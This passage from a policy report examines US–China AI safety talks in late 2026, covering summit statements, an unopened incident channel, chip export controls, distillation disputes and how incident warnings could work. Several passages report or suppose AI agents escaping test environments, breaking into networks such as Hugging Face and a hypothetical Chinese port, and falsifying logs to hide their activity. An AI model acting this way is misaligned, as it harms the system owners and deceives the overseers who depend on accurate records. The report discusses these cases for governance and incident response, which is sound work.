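- **NBC, 19 November.** "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," Trump said, but he added that the leaders "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported this as an agreement to establish guardrails.
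- **Fox News, 19 November.** Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.
- **APEC speech.** Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he also called for care with its "bad elements".

BigGo Finance's headline overstates what Trump said. Two leaders can both favor guardrails without agreeing to adopt any. A guardrail could be a safety test, a law, a telephone line or a limit on the size of models. Unless the term is defined, neither government could accuse the other of breaking an agreement on guardrails or know what to tell its own companies.

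Trump's remarks about regulation could be consistent, since he may want a few rules that Washington and Beijing set together but none from an international body. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* contrasted Xi's call for cooperation with Trump's warning about regulation. The two leaders do differ on global rules, where China supports a role for the UN. It is much less clear whether they differ on rules between their two governments, because neither has published a proposal.

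Bessent's CNBC interview gives another reason to doubt that the leaders settled any specific guardrails. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he cited the military understanding as a major result of Trump's trip. A completed agreement on testing or on the incident channel would have been an obvious result to mention too.

### Did the November round take place?

It isn't possible to confirm that officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November, partly because the governments never said publicly what would count as one. There are three candidates for such a round.

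The Korea Times wrote in September that the promised exchange was probably the leaders' meeting on 19 November, which The Straits Times previewed as "AI safety talks". Trump and Xi did discuss AI that day. If their conversation counts as the exchange, the governments kept their promise, and the main participants are known. But the leaders also discussed tariffs, farm goods and oil shipments, and their conversation would be a poor substitute for a session in which officials define what counts as an incident.

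The technical talks Rubio mentioned had taken place by 10 November, so they might fit the White House's "by November" timeline. Rubio gave no date or place and named no participants. He described the talks as an exchange of views, and neither government has called them the second round.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had formally confirmed a session on 27 November and were preparing for it under the trade mechanism. According to the newspaper, their teams had met in person and online to discuss the agenda, topics and participants. It said He Lifeng and Bessent had chaired the first session together, but did not say who would lead the second.

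The third candidate is closest to what seemed to be promised in the September texts. But United Daily News did not name an official who confirmed the date, and there is no known account of a session that day.

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November in its caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). This weakly suggests that Caixin's editors did not think the leaders' meeting had been the promised round, but they may have just repeated the September announcement without checking it.

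Chinese state media reported the New York session within a day, so they would probably have covered a session on 27 November similarly. The lack of a known report is only weak evidence that the session did not take place, because the two governments had already kept the details of their technical talks private and could have done so again.

### Is the incident channel working?

The channel is meant to help when one government can't tell whether it is facing an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, gave the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and wrote that it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The example is realistic, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

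Both governments have agreed to create the channel, but neither is known to have announced that it is open. The available reports suggest slow progress:

| Date | Reported status |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent worked on creating the channel in talks with Chinese officials |
| 24–26 September | Trump and Xi agreed to establish it, and both governments announced this |
| 10 November | Bessent still described it as something the sides had agreed to establish |
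| Mid-November | Nobody had said publicly what an incident was or who would sit at each end |
| 19 November | Veja reported that details were due in the following days |
| Early December | No known announcement that it had opened or that anyone had used it |

A channel may exist without having been announced, since the governments might keep the contact details private. But both would have good reason to publicise a working channel, because it would be the first practical result of their dialogue. He Lifeng and Bessent already know how to reach each other, but a call between two trade negotiators is a weak substitute for a channel whose staff know what to report and can quickly get a technical answer.

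In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss the subject, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A separate group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The dates and locations of both meetings are public, unlike those of the technical AI talks.

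The memorandum was still unfinished in November. The Korea Times attributed the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. Military officers have discussed dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft for decades, but AI officials are starting without a common definition of an incident. A delay of two or three months is therefore weak evidence that either government has lost interest in the AI channel.

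### What is expected in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit. The summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami, according to HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*. On 5 December, RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend.

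Rubio expects G20 leaders to discuss AI, but Washington is trying to shorten the summit's agenda, which it considers overloaded. The Trump–Xi meeting is a more natural place to announce an opening date for the channel or a result from the November talks. Neither government is known to have promised a date or a result.

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin have issued a joint statement. The Korea Times lists its subjects as UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI.

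The trade relationship through which China and the United States conduct their AI dialogue remains intact for now, despite the new American chip rule. On 24 November China extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. He Lifeng and Bessent therefore still have a working forum for the AI talks.

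### Each undertaking and its status

The table shows the position in early December 2026, before the Miami summit.

| Undertaking | Source | Do both sides confirm it? | Has it been carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI | Both governments, November 2023 | Yes | Once, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, November 2024 | Yes | Outsiders cannot check |
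| Establish the US–China AI dialogue | Both governments, September 2026 | Yes, under different names | One confirmed session, on 20 September |
| Hold the next exchange in November, or by then | Both governments, September 2026 | Yes | The leaders discussed AI on 19 November; a separate session is unconfirmed |
| Set up the incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | Yes | Not known to be operating |
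| Call the technology "super intelligence" | White House, September 2026 | No: Beijing still says "AI" | By Washington only |
| Exchange practices for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November 2026 | No: he described an expectation | No exchange is known |
| Have "minimum guardrails" | Trump, 19 November 2026 | No | No definition or text |
| Keep humans involved in major military operations | Bessent, 20 November 2026 | No | No joint text or way to check |

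## What stands in the way of cooperation between the two?

Five things obstruct cooperation on AI between China and the United States: the race for the lead, American export controls, mistrust over each other's conduct, mismatched agendas and officials, and domestic politics. Their importance depends on what the two governments want to agree on. The race would probably prevent a treaty limiting frontier models, but it does little to stop one government from warning the other about an accident. Mistrust is a bigger threat to a warning system, because warnings are useless unless the government receiving them believes them.

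### The race for the lead

A government that thinks it is ahead has little reason to accept limits, and it is hard to design a limit that neither side would see as favoring the other. Suppose American developers lead by seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. If both countries agreed not to build models above a certain capability level, the Americans would reach that level first and then wait while the Chinese caught up. If they agreed to a one-year pause instead, China would have to stay behind for that year, and the Americans would still be seven months ahead when it ended.

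Disclosing test results is also awkward for both countries. The one that is ahead would show its rival which abilities are within reach, and the one that is behind would reveal how far behind it is and in which areas.

In September, Trump claimed a US lead of at least a year and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. He also complained that "they want to stop our progress", though it is unclear whether he meant the Chinese or the Americans who were then asking for a slowdown.

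Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the size of the US lead in AI makes cooperation harder. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. A government that expects to catch up would give up more by accepting limits than one with no hope of winning, which might welcome a limit that stopped the leader from pulling further away.

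Beijing suspects that American rules are meant to hold China back. In September a commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and trying to suppress competition, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In November foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Washington "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chip*.

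Neither spokesperson was talking about safety rules, so their remarks are only indirect evidence that Beijing distrusts such rules. But the two subjects are raised together. In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked for both slower development and continued limits on chip sales to China, and a Chinese official is unlikely to consider the first request without the second.

The best reply to the racing argument is that it applies much less to warnings than to limits or sharing technology. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, the United States can tell Beijing without giving China the model. Bessent made a similar point about the military understanding he described in November, saying it had "nothing to do with competition".

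A side's belief that it is winning can even help talks start. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions on AI, The Straits Times reported. Chan still considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely. If Chan is right about Trump's confidence, a Chinese model good enough to shake it might deprive the dialogue of its main American supporter.

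### Export controls

#### What Washington restricts

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. At first, whether a chip needed a licence depended on its total performance. A year later the United States added a test of performance relative to size, so that Chinese buyers could not get the same computing power by using more, smaller chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that American officials would presume against granting licences for China, and that the restriction also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

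Washington also restricts the machines that make chips. When the Commerce Department tightened those rules in December 2024, it said it wanted to impair China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors for weapons and AI (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

The Trump administration made one large exception in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

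Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. A developer in Beijing could not buy the best Nvidia chips but could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its training on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

#### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department's new rule restricts that renting. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American export rules use for chips.

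The limit works out to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 more advanced chips. So a data centre in Norway could rent 500 H200s to a Chinese developer without a licence, but not 1,000, and it could not avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

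The rule has several other parts that matter to Chinese developers:

- It covers chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts renting to a large Chinese customer next year will need permission even if it bought its chips years ago.
- Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American and the seller files monthly reports.
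- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos or products for users, can qualify for an exemption.

The legal basis for the US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips is open to dispute. The Commerce Department now says its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The rule is also interim, with comments open until January, so officials can still change it.

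#### Whether the controls give Washington leverage

The argument that chip controls provide leverage starts with evidence that they hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot, which rents most of its training capacity and prefers overseas providers, expects the time between its major model releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has already missed its November release, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people who may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage, but the accounts fit what is publicly known about how the companies train their models.

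US curbs on overseas computing will not hurt all Chinese developers equally. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its own chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

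American export controls can delay China's best AI laboratories by half a year, so they should give the United States some leverage in negotiations. American officials review licences case by case, so they could loosen the controls gradually in return for concessions such as evidence that a Chinese developer had tested a model before release.

Chip controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to loosen them, and there is little sign that it is. Before the Geneva talks in 2024, American officials ruled out negotiating over chips. Bessent treats the controls as a way to keep the American lead, and trading them away would defeat that purpose. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he also said that when Washington loosened its rules on the H200, China placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If he is right, an offer of more chips may matter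 less to Beijing than Americans assume.

The opposing argument is that controls remove Beijing's reason to cooperate. If China's leaders expect the restrictions to tighten whatever they do about safety, they gain nothing by making concessions on it. The commerce ministry said the November rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But in the same statement it asked Washington to return to consultation.

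Cooperation has so far held up better than this argument predicts. The rule took effect on the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen, yet Beijing extended its pause on mineral export curbs five days later, even though it had answered American tariffs in 2025 with curbs on rare earths. China evidently did not think the rule was worth ending the talks over. This is weaker evidence about whether Beijing would accept a burdensome limit on its own developers while the controls remain, and the argument looks much stronger on that question.

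### Distillation, hacking and spying

#### Copying through a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger and more capable one. A developer sends the "teacher" model thousands of questions, collects its answers and trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. The student picks up some, but not all, of the teacher's skills at a much lower cost, which is attractive to a company short of chips.

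Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents and found that training Chinese AI models on the outputs of American ones, a form of distillation, had spread from research into industry with official encouragement. The report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The dispute is over Chinese developers doing it in secret, on a large scale and against the wishes of the American companies.

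American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side called it a standard technique and said it was open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. That month Bessent wrote that for covert, industrial-scale copying, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless and showed a double standard, since American companies used distillation too.

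The scale of distillation by Chinese developers is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. That count rests on the company's own suspicions and does not show how much the exchanges improved any Chinese model. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture. But one of the people who spoke to Reuters about Zhipu's delay blamed it partly on better American safeguards against distillation, which could hardly have delayed Zhipu unless it had been relying on outputs from American models.

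Safety talks face a practical difficulty because useful evidence about a model can also be used to train other models. A detailed test report might include thousands of a model's answers to hard questions, which is roughly what a developer would want for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. American companies therefore have a reason to share scores and withhold transcripts, even though a foreign tester would learn more from the transcripts.

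The dispute did not prevent the September agreement. Officials from both countries were discussing AI in New York less than two weeks after the advisory. Beijing has also said it is willing to act against theft, which leaves some room for cooperation if the two sides could agree on when distillation counts as theft.

#### Accidents that look like attacks

Each government also fears that the other will use AI to break into its computers. Bessent has warned of Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and China's minister of state security has named American models as threats to Chinese infrastructure. If an AI agent broke into either country's systems, officials there would therefore already be expecting an attack.

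Washington could find it hard to convince Beijing that an intrusion by AI agents was an accident. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, VOA reported. Logs are the first evidence an American official would want to show Beijing, and if the agents had altered them, Beijing would have to take a rival's word that the intrusion was accidental.

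#### The Megaspeed case

Suspicions of espionage became unusually public in autumn 2026. The New York Times reported in October that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China rejects the report. Investigators already suspected Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, of helping restricted chips reach China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging a relationship with the former executive, and the company reinstated him 11 days later.

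The case had little effect on the talks. Trump said he did not raise it with Xi, according to Mint, and Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore seems to have been right in predicting that it would not dominate the agenda. It had a larger effect in Washington, where it helped those who wanted tighter chip rules.

#### Chinese complaints about sanctions

Chinese officials complain that Washington punishes the companies and laboratories it says it wants to hear from. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's counterpart to the safety institutes, is on the US Entity List. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although the Commerce Department had approved 225,000 chips for the two. Guo described the November rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its laws to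 business between other countries.

An American tester who wants to compare methods with the academy has to ask a lawyer first. This remains an obstacle even if the US government is right that it lists each company for its military links and not for its AI research.

### Different agendas and different officials

Washington mostly wants to talk about severe risks, while Beijing also wants to talk about development and access to technology. This was a problem in Geneva, and the September texts did not resolve it. In them, both governments promised to discuss the "benefits" of AI as well as its risks, and China can reasonably say that those benefits include access to chips.

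The two governments can work around this difference. They can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without agreeing on how to help Kenya build data centres. The difference would matter more if Beijing made progress on access a condition of progress on incidents, but it has not publicly done so.

Choosing the officials is a more practical difficulty. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. He also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. China's rules on network incidents require some of this reporting, while the June 2026 US executive order on frontier AI relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

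Bessent is involved in AI safety because the executive order put his department, the Treasury, in charge of pre-release model access, along with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Under this arrangement, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the main civilian testing body, was left with a consultative role, according to Tanner and colleagues.

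This arrangement makes the dialogue awkward. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it also wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council, so He Lifeng is negotiating with the department behind his government's main complaint. The NSA, which helps decide which American models are dangerous enough to need special attention, accused six Chinese companies of copying. The same officials could in principle trade a concession on chips for one on safety, but they are unlikely to be comfortable sharing information.

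Secrecy makes cooperation harder. The American process for deciding which frontier models the order covers is classified, and China has not said publicly which agency would handle a warning. Each government may therefore be unable to tell the other which models it is worried about, or even which agency is responsible for them.

### Politics in the two capitals

#### Washington

Congress is close to making the export controls harder to relax. Lawmakers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for the last half century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

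| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools, then impose them if they do not |

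Lau and colleagues describe the first bill as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. None of the three bills had become law by early December. If they pass, Trump will have less to offer Xi, because a president can loosen a rule set by one of his own departments much more easily than a statute.

The pressure comes from both parties. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip sales. Republicans such as John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for President Biden, claimed that the controversy over Huang had driven the rule, which would mean its timing had more to do with a scandal than with any plan for the talks.

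Trump's officials have also disagreed among themselves. Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether a promise from one department would bind another.

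However, some political pressure in the United States favours cooperation. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Members of both parties have started a House caucus on AI safety, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Such a law would give Washington the domestic reports that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs. Some Democrats go much further. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development. Trump opposes a pause, and it would be very hard to sustain without China.

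#### Beijing

The constraints on Xi are much harder to see. He faces no midterm elections, and Chinese officials do not argue in public as Bessent and Lutnick have. The most likely constraint is the priority the Party gives to technological self-reliance. Each new American restriction strengthens the case of officials who want to spend on Chinese chips rather than depend on American goodwill. It also makes any limit on Chinese models look like a concession under pressure.

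Xi can probably keep a promise more reliably than Trump if he chooses to make one, but outsiders would get less warning if he changed his mind. This is an inference from policy, since there is no good public record of the debate.

### Which obstacles a narrow agreement could survive

A narrow agreement would commit the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents and perhaps compare published testing methods. It would not limit either side's models or give the other side access to them. The table starts with the obstacle most likely to destroy such an agreement.

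| Obstacle | Could a narrow agreement survive it? | What could still break the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust over conduct | Only if both sides protect what they are told | One side uses a warning to find a weakness, or treats an honest one as a lie |
| Mismatched officials and secrecy | Yes, once both appoint technical staff | Nobody with the right knowledge answers |
| Domestic politics | Probably | New sanctions or a scandal lead one side to suspend contact |
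| Export controls | Yes, on the evidence of November | Beijing retaliates by closing the channel |
| The race for the lead | Yes | One side asks for details that reveal how its rival's models work |

Mistrust ranks first among the obstacles because Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension but would last only if the two governments could protect sensitive information. The race ranks last, mainly because of Chan's remark about Trump's leeway. The order of the obstacles in between is based on events from September to November, when the talks continued through the distillation dispute, the Megaspeed scandal and the new chip rule.

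None of these analysts ranked the obstacles, and Triolo, Chan and McGuire all work for American organisations. A Chinese analyst might well put export controls first, since China's foreign and commerce ministries both said the November rule went against what the leaders had agreed. Three months is also a short period to judge from, and the February deadline for data centres has not yet arrived.

For a treaty that limited frontier models, the race and the export controls would become the biggest obstacles, because each government would have to give up something it believes it needs to win. McGuire doubts that the two countries' relationship can support anything so ambitious, and thinks September's modest results may be close to the most they can achieve.

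## What could the two governments do together, and how would it work?

The most practical joint step for China and the United States is to get the incident channel working. Each government would have to admit to some accidents but would not have to reveal how its models work. Exchanging testing methods is harder, because a good test for a dangerous skill can also help someone build that skill. A treaty limiting AI development would be harder still, since inspectors would need to know where each country keeps its advanced chips and what it uses them for.

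| Option | What each side reveals | What it gains | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That one of its models has caused harm or nearly did | Time to limit the damage, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | The company never reports the incident, or the other government doesn't believe the warning |
| Exchange of testing methods | How it looks for dangerous behaviour | Better tests, and a sense of how well the other side understands a risk | One side uses the methods to improve its models, or the talks stay too general to help |
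| Joint research on verification | Some details of its hardware and software | Tools that both governments trust | One side hides a flaw in the tools |
| Limits on development | Where its advanced chips are and what they do | Assurance that its rival has stopped too | Secret data centres, or one side leaving the agreement |

### Warning each other about incidents

#### Reporting at home

A government can only pass on warnings it has received. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. Companies that signed September's voluntary White House accord promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to report them to a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing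 ways to report AI incidents, but it is not a regulator and can't make companies use them.

Some US states do have reporting laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", but in most cases only after someone has suffered harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one exception they found is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

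China has more power over its companies, and its rules on network incidents already cover part of the problem. Lee and Hedlin think China's main weakness is that authority and expertise are in different institutions. Many of the most experienced technical people work at private institutes that can't demand a company's best model or its internal records. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends setting up dedicated channels between Chinese frontier developers and the authorities before an emergency.

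Both countries would also need to decide whether companies should report near misses. An agent that staff stop just before it escapes a test environment may have the same flaw as one that escapes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists explicit coverage of near misses as a criterion for judging national reporting systems, so experts at an official Chinese forum already accept the idea.

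#### Choosing a threshold

American experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government warns the other. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

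Triolo's trigger could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them carefully. Under Chan's trigger, the warning might arrive after the hospital had closed.

Gomez and colleagues propose a middle option. They would escalate three kinds of incident immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from international health rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Most other incidents would be escalated only if they caused severe harm and required more than one country to contain them. A near miss that exposed a flaw in other systems would lead to a lower-level alert.

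Applying these criteria to ten incidents led to escalation for five, an alert for two and no international response for three. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which suggests that the criteria can miss warning signs. Another was a case of military targeting, which got no response because existing rules often exclude military AI. That exclusion would leave a large gap in cooperation between China and the United States, because an intrusion by a military AI agent would be especially easy to mistake for an attack.

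Small incidents that share a cause also need to be counted together. If one faulty model makes 300 weak attempts to enter 300 Chinese websites, each attempt may fall below the threshold. Gomez and colleagues would assess such incidents as a group, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures.

The governments must also settle which of them is responsible for reporting an incident. On 10 November, Bessent said each country would notify the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. That works for a model running inside an American or Chinese laboratory, but it works badly for an open-weight model that a criminal in a third country has downloaded and altered, because the original developer may know nothing about the incident.

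#### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American laboratory is testing how well an AI agent finds software flaws. The agent escapes the test environment and enters the network of a port in Ningbo, on China's east coast. It copies some files but doesn't stop any cranes. This case is invented but realistic, given how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

A working channel might handle it as follows, with times that are only illustrative:

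1. **First hour.** The laboratory's staff notice traffic to unfamiliar addresses. They cut the agent's connection and save a copy of its records.
2. **Third hour.** The laboratory tells a designated US agency. No federal law requires this, so today the step would depend on the company's goodwill.
3. **Fifth hour.** The agency's technical staff compare the incident with the agreed threshold. The developer lost control of the agent, so the incident qualifies although the port is still working.
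4. **Sixth hour.** An American duty officer sends a short written message to a Chinese counterpart, who confirms receiving it.
5. **Seventh hour.** Chinese officials tell the port what to look for. They compare the message with the port's own records and reply that the activity has stopped, or that it hasn't.
6. **Following days.** The Americans send corrections and, once they understand the cause, a brief explanation.

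The message needs enough detail for the port to act on, but not enough to copy the agent.

| Put in the message | Leave out |
|---|---|
| When the agent entered, and the network addresses it used | The model's weights, design and training data |
| Which of the port's systems it is known to have reached | Full transcripts of what it wrote |
| Whether it is still running | How the laboratory protects its other systems |
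| How to block it | Other test results |
| How certain the sender is, and whom to ask | The names of individual staff |

The hardest decision is whether to share details of the software flaw that let the agent in. The port needs to know about it, but if American ports use the same software, describing the flaw would give Chinese hackers a way into those ports. The Americans could first explain how to block the intrusion, ask the software's maker to repair the flaw, and send the details once a repair was available. But if the repair took weeks, the Chinese would reasonably suspect that Washington was keeping the flaw for its own hackers.

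The United States would admit that one of its laboratories had lost control of an agent, but would lower the risk of retaliation. China would get help clearing the port's network, though its replies might reveal which systems the port uses and whether the port's defenders had noticed the intrusion.

The exchange would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, because a government hacker could send equally accurate details along with a false excuse. The account would be easier to believe if the laboratory kept a second set of records that the agent couldn't falsify, and if warnings about earlier incidents had been prompt and accurate.

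If a Chinese AI agent entered the computer systems of a port in Houston, Beijing's decision to tell Washington would probably be the slowest step. The two governments could speed it up by authorising duty officers in advance to send a first notice that reports the facts without accepting blame. More serious cases would go to more senior officials. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

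Both sides would also need rules for protecting what they learn. They could agree to use a warning only to contain the incident and publish it only with the sender's consent. International aviation rules offer a precedent, because they require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. The drawback is that Washington might learn of serious negligence at a Chinese company through the channel and be unable to use the warning as grounds for sanctions.

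#### What Cold War hotlines can teach

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, compares the incident channel to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried written text, and operators tested it constantly. An AI channel could copy both practices, since a written message is easier to translate accurately than a phone call, and regular tests show whether anyone is at the other end.

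But the comparison fails in three ways. American and Soviet leaders controlled their own missiles, whereas the American and Chinese governments may not know what a private company's agent is doing. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, but an intruder in a network can hide its origin. Leaders hoped they would never have to discuss a nuclear incident, while agents may cause small incidents every month, too many for a president to handle.

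Two less famous Cold War arrangements are closer to what the AI channel needs, because together they set out what each side would report and who would report it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. In 1988, they opened staffed centres in both capitals to exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests.

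A crisis line also helps only if the other side answers. During the 2023 balloon incident, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis telephone line, but China's military did not connect the call. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recounts this in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* and warns that the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident.

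Frequent use might reduce that risk, because technical staff who exchange test messages every week would have less need to ask their leaders before replying. Separating the channel from other disputes may also help. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were not part of the American proposal in September. Neither measure would guarantee an answer during a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing suspended several dialogues with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022.

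### Exchanging testing methods

American and Chinese officials could also compare how they test models for dangerous abilities. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his version of this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks at home for its own reasons, and the two would share some methods without binding promises. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this is worthwhile because the effects of a dangerous accident in either country could spread to the other.

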